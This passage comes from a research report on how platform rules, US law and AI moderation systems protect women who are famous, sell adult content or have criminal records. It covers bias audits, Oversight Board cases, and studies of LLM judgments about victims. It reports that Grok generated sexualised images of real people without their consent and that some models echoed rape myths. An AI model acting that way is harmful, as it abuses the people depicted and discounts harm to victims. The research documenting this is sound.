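| "Worthless whore" | Comes down | Comes down | Comes down |
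| "You're the ugliest woman on this beach" | Comes down | Comes down, because it is on her own photo | Comes down |
| "You are filth" | Comes down | Stays up | Comes down, unless she is a full public figure |
| "You disgust me" | Comes down if she reports it | Stays up | Comes down if she is private and reports it |
| "You're a thief" | Stays up | Stays up | Stays up |

An LLM judge that left "You are filth" under the celebrity's photo would be following the rule. If it left "worthless whore" under the photo of the woman who sells adult content, it would be discounting harm to her, because the tiers contain no exception for sex workers. If she passed a million followers, however, she would drop to the celebrity's level of protection.

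The woman with the fraud conviction is the hardest to classify. She could be a private individual, a full public figure because of the news coverage, or a limited scope public figure because she never sought it. It is unclear whether she became famous "through involuntary means", since she chose to commit fraud. A moderator who thinks she deserved the coverage may be more likely to decide that she did not, and she would then lose Tier 2 protection. Tier 3 also makes an exception for contempt "in the context of criminal allegations". This lets people accuse others of crimes in angry terms, which victims may need to do. But a moderator could stretch the exception to cover any insult to a person with a criminal record, even one that never mentions the crime.

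Meta withdraws all four tiers of protection only from people who belong to organisations it has designated as dangerous. This is its clearest written penalty for past conduct. An ordinary criminal conviction does not have this effect. Meta also gives extra protection from coordinated mass harassment to people at heightened risk of offline harm, including human rights defenders, election officials and victims of violent tragedies. It does not name sex workers, though they might qualify under a general entry for designated at-risk groups.

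A classifier may detect that "You disgust me" expresses contempt, but the self-reporting requirement means Meta can't remove the comment under Tier 3 until the woman reports it. When Meta began removing unwanted sexual commentary about public figures in 2021, Davis explained a similar requirement by saying that what counts as unwanted can be subjective, so Meta relies on the person experiencing it. A moderator may also be unable to tell when friends are insulting each other affectionately. But the requirement fails to protect women who never see the comment, or who have stopped reporting because they expect nobody to help.

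### Rules on YouTube and X

YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* have no separate tiers for famous adults. YouTube bans "unwanted sexualization" of any identifiable person, which includes describing someone in a lewd, degrading and sexually explicit way. It may make an exception for debates about people in positions of power, such as senior officials and the heads of major multinational companies. An actress does not hold such a position, so the written policy gives her the same protection as an unknown woman.

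However, YouTube's rule on ordinary insults is narrower than Meta's. It covers prolonged insults or slurs about a person's "intrinsic attributes", such as their body, membership of a protected group or having survived sexual assault. A single "You disgust me" would probably stay up whoever the target was. YouTube treats the four women more equally partly because it gives none of them much protection from milder insults.

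YouTube also protects some people accused of serious wrongdoing. It bans videos of vigilantes restraining or assaulting people, and videos of staged meetings, held without police present, in which people accuse someone of gross misconduct with a minor. Rule writers can therefore choose to protect people even when the accusation against them is very serious.

Fame matters more on X. Its *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026) forbids content that sexualises or exposes an identifiable adult without explicit consent, but allows images taken in "public or commercial settings", including paparazzi shots of celebrities in revealing clothes. It also allows widely circulated photos of public figures. X has had a broader rule against posting photos of private people without their permission, and *Private Content* (2024) excluded public figures entirely.

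If a subscriber reposts a video by the woman who sells adult content, the words "commercial settings" in X's exception could cover it because she made it for sale. But X also bans non-consensual explicit nudity and sexual activity, without limiting the ban to unpaid material. An LLM judge given both passages would have to choose between them, and any bias it has about sex work could affect the choice.

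### Intimate images made for sale

Meta is more explicit about commercial images. Under Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation*, an image counts as non-consensual intimate imagery only if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. The image is non-commercial, and someone produced it in a private setting.
2. The person in it is nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose. AI-made images count.
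3. At least one accepted signal indicates that the person did not consent to the sharing.

Suppose a subscriber copies a lingerie video from the woman's paid page and posts it on Facebook. The video fails Meta's first condition because she made it for sale. She can prove that she never agreed to the reposting, but that proof is relevant only to the third condition. Good evidence outweighed her line of work in the earlier calculation, but here it can't make up for failing the first condition.

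Meta's earlier wording protected her more. Its change log shows that the first condition once read "non-commercial or produced in a private setting". A commercial video filmed in her bedroom met that condition because the setting was private, but it fails the current one, which requires both. The Oversight Board quoted the old wording in July 2024 and the new wording in June 2026, so Meta made the change between those dates. The new wording may only describe what moderators were already doing.

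Her explicit videos would usually come down anyway, because Meta has a separate policy against nudity and sexual activity, regardless of consent. The exclusion matters most for images that don't meet Meta's definition of nudity, such as pictures in lingerie. It also matters before anyone posts an image, because the rule on non-consensual imagery forbids threatening to share, offering or asking for such images only when they are non-commercial. Meta also forbids blackmail, in which someone threatens to expose intimate images to get money, favours or more images, and that ban covers commercial images too.

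The first condition also concerns the image rather than the woman. If she sells videos but once took a private photograph for a partner, that photograph has the same protection as anyone else's. A moderator that knows she sells videos may still assume that every nude picture of her came from her paid page. No rule requires that assumption, so it would discount the harm to her, although the image might only be called commercial in the written verdict.

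### How Meta infers that consent is missing

Meta treats the third condition as met if the caption, comments or page title show that the poster wants revenge, if an independent source (such as a police record, a news report or a representative of the victim) confirms that the image is non-consensual, or if the person in the image, or someone with the same name, reports it.

Each signal helps some victims more than others. Journalists are more likely to write about leaked pictures of a celebrity than of an office worker. A matching name is less useful to a woman who works under a stage name, though she can still file a report as the person depicted. An offender can avoid the rule on vengeful captions by writing a compliment instead.

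The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) examined how these differences affected two famous women. An AI-made image on Instagram showed an Indian public figure nude, and one on Facebook showed an American public figure nude and being groped. Automation produced opposite results in the two cases. Meta's experts had already removed an identical copy of the American image and added it to a *matching bank*, a store of digital fingerprints that lets software recognise known images. The software therefore removed the new copy automatically.

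A user reported the Indian image as pornography, but Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours because no one had reviewed it, and automatically closed the user's appeal too. At the time, Meta could close reports this way for every type of violation except child sexual abuse material, if its software did not detect a high likelihood of a violation. Meta removed the image only after the Board took up the case, and banked it only after the Board asked why it had not done so. Meta said it had banked the American image because of news reports, and that there had been no such reports about the Indian one.

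The Oversight Board found that both images broke the Tier 1 rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop", which needs no proof of missing consent. It recommended moving that rule into the policy on sexual exploitation, replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual", and using a broader term than "photoshop". It also recommended that Meta treat evidence of AI generation or manipulation as a signal of missing consent, and drop the non-commercial and private-setting condition for such images. That last change would have helped women who sell adult content, because a deepfake could then break the rule even if it was commercial. In 2025 Meta added AI-made images to the second condition, but it kept the non-commercial and private-setting condition.

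The Board also considered a more radical change, in which Meta would presume that all intimate images were non-consensual unless it had evidence otherwise. It rejected the idea because automated tools would remove too much legitimate content. In its submission, the Indian organisation Breakthrough Trust described the attitude that such rules have to counter, saying that police and courts in India often ask women why they put pictures of themselves online at all, even when the sexual images are fake.

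In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided a case about a woman who was not famous. *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* describes an eight-second Instagram video, apparently made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress with her underwear briefly visible. Meta's software flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but did not give it enough priority for a person to review it. Two users then reported it and one of them appealed, but again no person reviewed it. The user who appealed told the Board that the video impersonated a friend, who had not consented and had already closed her account.

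After the Board asked about the case, Meta's experts reviewed the video and decided to leave it up for adults only. Meta explained that they had no indication it showed "a real person", but said the same video would have broken the rule if the woman had reported it herself. She lost protection because she had not reported it, and nothing in the decision suggests that anyone held her past against her. News reports might have protected a celebrity in the same position.

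The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the video, finding that it met all three conditions and that AI-made impersonation is non-consensual by default. It recommended that Meta add sexualised AI impersonation of real people to the signals of missing consent, let users name trusted friends or relatives who can report for them, and create a separate reporting category for such content. At the time, Meta's specialised form for reporting intimate images was available only to residents of Texas and Florida.

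Before the decision, the Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* had objected that Meta judged the video only as nudity. But Meta told the Board that the video also did not violate its rules on exploitation and harassment. Still, the objection fits the outcome, because an age limit keeps teenagers from seeing the video but does very little for the woman in it.

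Meta removed the video but has resisted the main recommendation. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), updated in September, calls the new signal operationally unfeasible and warns that it could lead to the removal of consensual images, such as an AI picture that a woman shares of herself. That is a good objection to treating every AI-made image as non-consensual, but a weaker one to the Board's 2026 proposal, which was limited to impersonation and would require evidence from the context. Meta is still assessing whether friends could report on a victim's behalf, and its main worry is that it can't verify at scale who has permission to do so.

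X, by contrast, lets anyone report an intimate image. If X is unsure about consent to an image that isn't explicit, it limits the image's visibility until it hears from the victim. Under these written rules, a friend's report could have reduced the video's audience while X waited. The two Board cases can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, because the Board selects cases for the issues they raise. Measuring how often reports lead to removal takes a systematic audit.

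### The Take It Down Act

US law treats consent more carefully than Meta's policy does, but it also contains a commercial exception. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from force, fraud and coercion. Under the Act, agreeing to the creation of an intimate image or showing it to someone else does not establish consent to its publication.

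Participants in the vignette studies may have inferred from Paola's request to film herself with Giorgio that she agreed to his posting the video. Under those two provisions of the Act, her request would not establish that agreement.

The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an authentic intimate image of an adult if four conditions hold:

- The publisher obtained or created the image in circumstances where they knew, or should have known, that the person could reasonably expect privacy.
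- The person did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a "public or commercial setting".
- What the image depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

For deepfakes that look authentic, publication without consent replaces the first condition, and the other three stay the same. The maximum prison sentence for either offence is two years when the victim is an adult.

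The meaning of "what is depicted" could decide whether the crime covers sex workers. The law professor Jess Miers points out in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that the phrase might refer to the body parts or sexual acts in the image rather than to the image itself. On that reading, a woman who had ever sold nude pictures would have exposed "what is depicted" commercially, so the crime would not cover even a private photograph that an ex-boyfriend stole. If the phrase refers to the image itself, the crime would exclude only the pictures she sold.

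The two readings give different results for a deepfake video of a woman who sells nude pictures. The video shows an event that never happened, so she can't have exposed that event anywhere, and the narrower reading would protect her. The broader reading would not, because she has exposed her body by selling the pictures. The text does not rule out the broader reading, though it would be odd for one sale to cancel her protection for every later image when Congress wrote separately that consent to an image's creation is not consent to its publication.

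The Act also requires platforms to remove images on request, with no commercial exception. Congress gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a process for people to report intimate images of themselves published without their consent. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. If a subscriber reposts a woman's nude video, she can therefore demand its removal even if the subscriber has committed no crime under the Act. An LLM judge prompted with only Meta's three conditions could wrongly reject her request because the video was commercial.

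An authorised person can make the request for her, so the law already allows something close to the trusted reporters that the Board wants. But it would probably not have helped the woman in the Instagram video, because visible underwear is not enough to make an image intimate under the law. According to Miers, the legal definition covers exposed genitals, pubic areas, anuses and female nipples, and images that display sexual fluids.

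### Criticism, consent and over-removal

The best argument for protecting public figures less is that they could otherwise use harassment rules against their critics. If Tier 3 covered government ministers, a minister who had just cut disability benefits could report every "You disgust me" and have it removed. International human rights law extends freedom of expression to "deeply offensive" speech, and the Oversight Board applies that standard to Meta. The risk of misuse is real. Miers quotes President Trump telling Congress, before the Take It Down Act passed, "I'm going to use that bill for myself too". Public figures also have more ways to get help, as the Board observed in 2026.

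This argument justifies less protection for people with power, but Meta's definition also covers many people without it, such as someone who posts cooking videos to 1.1 million followers but holds no office and makes no decisions that the public needs to criticise. YouTube's exception for officials and business leaders fits the argument better. The need for criticism also doesn't justify sexual abuse of anyone. Davis acknowledged this in 2021 when she described attacks on a public figure's appearance as unnecessary and often unrelated to that person's work. Leaving abuse up can also suppress speech. Meta told the Oversight Board that harassment leads public figures to censor themselves and silences people who witness it.

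The case for excluding commercial images is that covering them could hurt adult performers, who want their promotional pictures to circulate. A moderator often can't tell a stolen clip from an advertisement, so if platforms removed every sexual image without proof of consent, performers would be among the first to lose their income. The Take It Down Act creates a similar risk. Miers notes that a person requesting removal needs only a good-faith statement that the image is non-consensual, not one sworn under penalty of perjury, and faces no opposing argument from the uploader. The Act also shields platforms from liability when they remove lawful material in good faith. Someone could therefore harm a performer by filing false requests against her posts.

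But being famous or doing sex work is not consent to abuse. A subscriber who buys a video has permission to watch it, but not to post it under the woman's real name where her family can find it. The Take It Down Act recognises this distinction when a woman sends a picture to her boyfriend, and it is hard to see why the distinction should no longer apply when the viewer has paid.

Meta could also protect performers' advertising without its first condition by presuming that commercial images are consensual until the person depicted reports one. Most promotions would stay up, since performers have little reason to report their own. Meta already accepts such reports as evidence of a lack of consent when images are non-commercial. False reports would remain a problem, as they are for every rule that relies on reports.

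The case is harder when a performer signs a contract with a studio and later wants her films taken down. She consented to publication at the time, and the studio may have paid her for it. Miers notes that the Take It Down Act does not settle what happens when someone withdraws consent. A platform might reasonably refuse to decide such contract disputes, but that would justify only a narrow exception for licensed films. Meta's condition also excludes a woman who never licensed anything and whose subscriber stole her video.

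## What audits of moderation systems have found about who is protected

Researchers use audits to find out what a platform's moderation software does, as opposed to what protection its written rules promise. They send the system many test posts or reports and record the results. Audits test moderation itself, whereas most experiments on victim blaming ask people to rate invented cases. But nearly all the audits described here vary the target's group, such as race, religion or gender, rather than anything the target has done, so they provide only indirect evidence about how past conduct affects moderation.

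### How a swap audit works

The standard audit changes only the target of an abusive sentence. An auditor might send a classifier "I hate Muslims" and "I hate Christians" and compare the scores. Any difference comes from the group named. If the scores fall on opposite sides of a platform's threshold for removal, the platform protects only one of the groups. Kath and colleagues treat comparisons between groups as central to auditing and cite a 2024 study by Dutta that stress-tested a language model's safety filter on 1,266 groups.

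Auditors also count mistakes on posts that people have already labelled. A *false negative* is an abusive post that the system misses, which leaves the target unprotected. A *false positive* is a harmless post that the system flags, which silences the speaker, often a member of the group the system is supposed to protect. Counting mistakes is a cruder method than swapping, because posts about different groups differ in more than their target. If a system misses more abuse of disabled people, the abusive posts about them in the test may have been subtler.

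However, swapping only works if the words are interchangeable. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) restricted its swaps to 34 pairs of neutral terms and used mostly short, explicit sentences, because some combinations of target and sentence call up a stereotype. Past conduct makes this problem worse. "She sleeps with strangers for money" is a degrading falsehood about a nurse but could be a plain description of an escort's job. If the two versions got different scores, an auditor couldn't tell whether the system had discounted the harm to the escort or responded to the change in meaning. A sentence such as "You disgust me" avoids this problem because it means the same thing when said to either person.

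### Famous names

The early test most relevant to fame and reputation swapped the names of real people. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, gave a toxicity classifier the sentence "I hate" followed by the name of a singer. The score was 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna. A platform that removed comments scoring above 0.75 would have removed the sentences about Timberlake and Perry but kept those about Swift and Rihanna.

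For the main test, the three Google researchers collected 1,000 real comments containing "he", "she" or a similar pronoun from each of four sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit and a fitness forum. They replaced the pronoun with names from a list of controversial people, compiled based on how often Wikipedia users edited each person's page. On average, the highest and lowest scores for the same comment were 0.10 to 0.12 apart, depending on the name used. The standard deviation was only about 0.02, so a few names accounted for much of the gap.

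Small shifts in score could still change whether a comment was labelled toxic. Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the classifier's labels for comments containing a pronoun with its labels for the same comments with a name in its place. Depending on the threshold, 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic in either version were labelled toxic in only one. Names also tended to affect the score more in comments that had scored low to begin with, since a blatant insult gets a high score whoever it is about.

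All the people on the list were well known, so fame alone can't explain the differences between them. Compared with pronouns, some names raised the score by more than 0.03 on average and others lowered it by almost 0.02, so this classifier did not discount hostile comments about every famous person. Politicians and actors had higher scores than musicians and athletes. The researchers suggest that if a name often appears in negative text, a model may come to treat the name itself as negative.

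A classifier that has learned to associate a disreputable person's name with hostility gives abuse of that person a higher score and is more likely to remove it. This is the opposite of what a theory of victim blaming would predict, because people who blame a target take the abuse less seriously. The classifier is also more likely to remove fair criticism of the person, or a neutral remark about them. A bad reputation could therefore lead a simple classifier to protect someone more, and a model that reasons about what people deserve to protect them less.

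### Commercial moderation services

Many news sites and smaller platforms rent moderation software from companies such as Google or Amazon, which score each comment sent to them. *Watching the Watchers* (Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer, 2024) is a preliminary audit of four such services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Developers seemed to have corrected most older biases concerning women, but all four services still flagged too much speech about LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. Most also failed to reliably detect hate speech against disabled, Asian and Latin American people.

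The larger 2025 audit added Perspective API, a free Google service that publishers including the New York Times have used. Hartmann and colleagues sent the five services more than five million queries about eight groups between March and August 2024. In the swap test, they compared each minority term with its majority counterpart in about 35,000 sentence pairs. Terms for most minorities raised the hate score. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, while the label "LGBTQ+" raised it by 0.05. Terms for Latin American people usually lowered the score slightly compared with "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias.

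These differences were mostly larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. Once a sentence contains an open threat or insult, its score is already near the maximum, so naming the group can add little. This is fairly reassuring for targets of explicit abuse. The services did much worse on hate that uses no slurs. Amazon's service missed 52% of the hate in ToxiGen, a test set with many such examples, while Microsoft's missed 64% and Perspective 75%. On a set of longer, more explicit comments, they missed 8%, 28% and 21% respectively.

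A low miss rate can also be misleading. Google's service missed under 2% of the explicit comments, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. In one test it flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. Such a system removes nearly all abuse of a group by removing nearly everything written about the group, including what its members write about themselves.

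Hartmann and colleagues also estimated how much each word had pushed a score up or down. Sexual words ("porn" for Amazon, "slut" and "raped" for Google) were among the strongest influences on posts that the services wrongly flagged as hateful. Friendly words such as "lucky", "brave" and "health" helped hateful posts pass as harmless. This is the closest the audit comes to examining how a person's sexual past affects moderation. The results suggest that such software would probably catch the stranger's "worthless whore" whatever the woman did for a living, but might also remove her own post about her work or about an assault. An insult in polite language, such as "Brave of her to show her face after all those videos", would have a better chance of staying up.

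### Who gets lower scores

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, ran a stricter swap test. They filled each of 333 sentence templates with seven groups, which gave 2,331 sentences, and measured how far each group's score was above or below the middle score for its template. Every model they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to the same sentences about women and disabled people. The largest shift, nearly 34 percentage points for Black people, came from ToxDect, a classifier trained specifically to reduce bias.

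To see how this affected detection, Jin and colleagues then gave the models more realistic posts written by an OpenAI model. The table shows the percentage of hateful posts about each group that three of the systems caught. Llama Guard 3, tested here in its larger version, is a language model that Meta adapted to classify unsafe content.

| Target of the hateful posts | ToxDect | Perspective API | Llama Guard 3 |
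|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 25% | 62% | 83% |
| Disabled people | 23% | 55% | 93% |
| Immigrants | 36% | 58% | 79% |
| Transgender people | 35% | 85% | 95% |
| Gay people | 81% | 95% | 99% |
| Black people | 96% | 97% | 98% |
| Muslims | 97% | 95% | 99% |

The posts differed across groups, so part of each gap may come from wording. Still, women were among the least protected groups in all three columns. This seems to contradict the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, which reported the most accurate moderation for posts about women. That audit used different posts and measured how well a service *ranks* them, meaning how often it scores a hateful post above a harmless one. A service can rank posts about women almost perfectly and still score the hateful ones just under the threshold for removal. Jin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they corrected Perspective's scores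 for its bias, it caught 78% of the hateful posts about women instead of 62%, with only a few more false alarms. An auditor who looked only at rankings could also miss a discount against sex workers or celebrities.

The larger Llama Guard model had smaller gaps than the smaller one, which suggests that more capable models depend less on the name of the group. Jin and colleagues also found that the models detected hate best when it expressed an intense stereotype and struggled when the stereotype was mild. The models often mistook anger or sadness *about* hate for hate. They could therefore remove a woman's furious reply to an abuser but leave up his milder insult.

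Few researchers have been able to run such tests inside a live platform. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) ran one on the video-streaming site Twitch. They used bots to post over 107,000 comments in private streams and recorded which ones AutoMod, Twitch's automated filter, held back. Even at its strictest setting, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments. It caught 12.3% of those about race, ethnicity or religion, the lowest rate for any category, and on some datasets it missed 98% of the hate aimed at people with mental disabilities.

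AutoMod relied heavily on slurs to detect hate. It caught about 7% of hateful comments in the two datasets of indirect hate, but when Shukla and colleagues added slurs to comments it had missed, it blocked all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless comments that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. A filter like this reacts to the words in a comment, so it cannot discount harm because of the target's past, but it leaves almost everyone exposed to abuse that contains no slurs.

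Twitch's filter did worst on race and religion, while the classifiers in Jin and colleagues' test did best on hate against Black people and Muslims. The least protected group varies by system, so a result from one company's software is a poor guide to another's. None of these audits tested the classifiers that Meta or TikTok run on their own platforms.

### Slurs that people use about themselves

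Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with pride or affection, so a moderator has to consider who is speaking as well as which word they used. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built 109 templates from tweets by non-binary users and had transgender and non-binary annotators judge whether each use was harmful. The five language models they tested did worst on posts that showed signs of coming from a member of the group the slur refers to, scoring at most 0.24 on a scale that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. Telling the models who the author was and asking them to reason step by step improved the results only a little.

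*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026), a newer audit, suggests that the problem has persisted after the move from classifiers to LLMs. It tested four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs, with Perspective API as an older baseline. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly every system scored below zero on the slur against Black people. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

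About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labelling every post "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. The definitions helped some systems and made others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most, but mainly because it became more lenient towards all the posts, including the derogatory ones.

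The definitions also changed the models' explanations, which picked up words from the prompt such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion". "Reclamatory" became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was *derogatory*. An LLM judge given a rule against victim blaming might likewise repeat the rule's language in its explanations without treating victims any differently, so an auditor has to compare the verdicts themselves.

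The audit's sample was small and entirely in English, some of the models were old, and WildGuard's developers had designed it to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Chance and Chang also had to convert very different outputs into one of two labels, reclaimed or derogatory. Neither they nor Dorn and colleagues tested how models judge an insult when its target has used the same word about herself. If a woman who sells adult content jokes in her profile that she is a whore, an LLM judge might wrongly treat it as acceptable for a stranger to call her one.

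### Refusing to write abuse

Language models can also protect people by refusing to produce harmful material about them. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether refusals depend on the target. They wrote 800 templates for harmful requests and combined them with 41 target groups to make 32,800 requests. They sent these to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a version of Llama 3.1, and sorted the answers into refusals, partial refusals (the model writes the material but adds a warning) and full compliance.

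| | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

Muslims were also among the most protected groups in every model, and all the models complied most often when the target was heterosexual people. GPT-4o was an exception on gender, where its differences could have been due to chance. When a request combined a highly protected group with a less protected one, the models tended to refuse about as often as they did for the highly protected group alone.

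The pattern suggests that developers trained these models to recognise attacks on groups with a well-known history of persecution, and that the protection is weaker for everyone else. This differs from blaming the victim, since nobody supposes that the models treat Canadians as deserving abuse, but the result for a target could be similar. Developers may have given less attention to abuse of sex workers or people with criminal records than to antisemitism. Models would then be less likely to refuse requests for such abuse, even if they had not learned to blame these groups. Khorramrouz and Levy did not test either group.

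### From group identity to past conduct

Together, the text audits show that automated systems can protect one target more than another from the same words, by enough to change the verdict. They do not show whether a target's past has that effect, because none varied whether the target did sex work or had a criminal record, and Prabhakaran and colleagues compared famous people only with one another and with pronouns.

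Audit results for protected groups can't be assumed to apply to people whose past conduct seems to invite harm, because hate speech policies cover a list of protected characteristics. OpenAI's moderation model, for example, defines hate by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. Occupation, fame and criminal history are not on the list, so an insult to a woman as a sex worker would fall under the company's separate harassment category, which covers "any target". Audits of hate speech detection therefore provide little evidence of how well the harassment category works. HateCheck, the collection from which Jin and colleagues took their templates, even includes abuse of unprotected groups as examples that a hate speech detector should *not* flag.

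In a swap audit, the sentence being judged names the group, whereas a woman's past is more likely to be in her profile or a news story. A classifier that sees only the comment would therefore pass any test of whether past conduct affects its decisions. An LLM judge that also receives the profile could fail such a test even if it treated every religious and ethnic group equally.

Group audits also do not show which direction an effect of past conduct would take, since the same past could raise a classifier's score and lower an LLM judge's estimate of the harm. Whether a system treats Muslims and Christians equally is therefore weak evidence of whether it treats a nurse and an escort equally.

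### Reporting intimate images on X

Audits of image moderation have mostly examined what platforms do after a report. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, used AI to create nude pictures of five fictional women. They posted each picture ten times on X, for a total of 50 posts from ten new accounts. Writing as the women in the pictures, they reported 25 posts under X's policy on non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringements. In both kinds of report, the woman said she did not consent to the post and asked X to remove it immediately.

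X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, after an average of about 20 hours. It removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity in the three weeks the researchers watched them. It temporarily suspended the five accounts with copyright reports but took no action against the other five. X appeared to handle copyright reports in batches, removing all the pictures of the same woman within minutes of each other, so the 25 removals may represent only about five separate decisions, but the difference is still too large to be an accident.

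Li and colleagues attribute X's different handling of copyright and nudity reports to the law. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act required X to act promptly on copyright notices, while its nudity policy was a promise that nobody could enforce. All five women in the pictures were young and white, and the reports gave ordinary details such as "student". The researchers chose this so that race and gender would not confuse the comparison. The audit therefore can't show whether X would have treated a sex worker or a celebrity differently, though removals under the nudity policy were already at or near zero.

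Copyright normally belongs to whoever took the picture, so a woman who sells adult videos she filmed herself can file a copyright complaint, which is the route that works, but a woman whose ex-boyfriend photographed her can't. Under Meta's rule on intimate images, the commercial origin of the videos counts against the woman who sells them, but it doesn't weaken her copyright claim. However, X passes the details in a copyright complaint, including the complainant's full name and street address, to the person who posted the image, which could be more dangerous than the video for a woman who works under a stage name.

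Since 19 May 2026, platforms that break the removal rules of the Take It Down Act have risked penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi (2026) in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. X now has a legal reason to act on both kinds of report, so the audit's figure of zero may be out of date. Li, the audit's lead author, told Hindi that the Act could fix the platform's failure, but that victims would still have to search for the images, report them and start again whenever they reappeared.

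### Sexualised images made by Grok

On X, people can publicly ask Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to edit a photograph. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had produced images in about 51,000 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the images from 50,041. A language model identified 2,643 likely cases of sexualised images of real people, and a human annotator confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041. Grok produced all of these images after X had announced restrictions on such content in January.

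Consent was hard to establish. In 57 of the conversations, the requester claimed to be the person in the picture. In the other 1,469, the request concerned someone else, which makes consent unlikely but doesn't rule it out. About 81% of the targets looked feminine. The researchers had the language model sort the targets by public role, counting each person in a conversation separately.

| Role of the target | Number | Share |
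|---|---|---|
| Content creator | 458 | 25.1% |
| Celebrity | 436 | 23.9% |
| Private individual | 414 | 22.7% |
| Other | 304 | 16.7% |
| Adult content creator | 113 | 6.2% |
| Politician | 97 | 5.3% |

When Fontana and colleagues checked a sample of these roles, the model had assigned the right one only 52% of the time. The human annotators also disagreed, most often over whether someone was a private individual or a creator, including an adult creator. Such errors matter most for small categories like adult creators. If one in ten of the people labelled as private individuals in fact sold adult content, the number of adult creators would rise by more than a third. An LLM judge that had to guess a woman's occupation from her photographs and profile would probably make similar mistakes, and it could then discount harm to women it had wrongly identified as sex workers.

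Even perfect labels would not show whether Grok protected some targets less than others, because the analysis includes only conversations in which Grok produced an image. The 113 images of adult creators could come from 113 requests, all of which Grok fulfilled, or from 1,130 requests, of which it refused nine in ten. The same uncertainty applies to the 414 images of private individuals, so adult creators could have had far less protection than private individuals or far more. To find out, researchers would also have to count the requests Grok refused and identify the target of each.

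## How language models judge victims of sexual offences

Several studies published since 2025 have tested how language models judge sexual offences, mostly using vignettes like those psychologists give to people. They come closer than audits of moderation systems to testing whether a woman's sexual past counts against her, but none tested whether a model applying a platform's rule would remove a post. Most measured related judgments, such as who is to blame, how moral the victim is or whether a defendant is guilty. One measured protection more directly by counting how often chatbots refused to write justifications for abuse.

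### Intimate images shared without consent

Peleg-Koriat, Klar-Chalamish and colleagues (2026), in *Reproduced by the Machine*, gave Grok 3, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten vignettes about intimate images shared without consent. The vignettes varied the length of the relationship, the victim's role and how much of the victim's body the images exposed. Earlier experiments on people had linked the first two to blame. Participants blamed a victim more after a single date than after a five-year relationship, and *Perceptions of victim and offender culpability in non-consensual distribution of intimate images* (2021) reports that people blamed a victim who had taken the images herself.

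All four models placed most of the blame on the offender, according to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, but some of their answers reflected rape myths. Grok 3 agreed with these myths the most, particularly in the more complex scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the least. Claude 4 Sonnet often declined to answer when the images were very revealing. The summary gives no scores, so the gap between Grok and Gemini could be large or small.

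A model can put most of the blame on the offender and still blame the victim more because of what she did. Suppose a model assigns the victim 5% of the blame when her ex-boyfriend took the picture secretly and 20% when she took it herself. The offender gets most of the blame in both cases, but the victim's share is four times as large in the second. Zvi and Shechory-Bitton's participants showed a similar pattern.

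Grok's results in complex scenarios matter for moderation because real reports are often complicated, and an LLM judge could count each added fact against the victim. But only ten vignettes tested the three details, and the result may depend on how the researchers worded them. The details also did not include sex work or the number of people the victim had slept with, and the closest of them to a sexual past was the victim's role.

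Claude is hard to compare with the other models because it sometimes refused to answer. Suppose a model's average score for agreement with rape myths is 1.5 on vignettes with unrevealing images and 2.5 on vignettes with revealing ones. If it answers five of each, its overall average is 2.0. If it answers all five with unrevealing images but only one with revealing images, its average falls to about 1.7, and it would look fairer only because it had skipped most of the cases where it did worse.

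### A woman who had first consented

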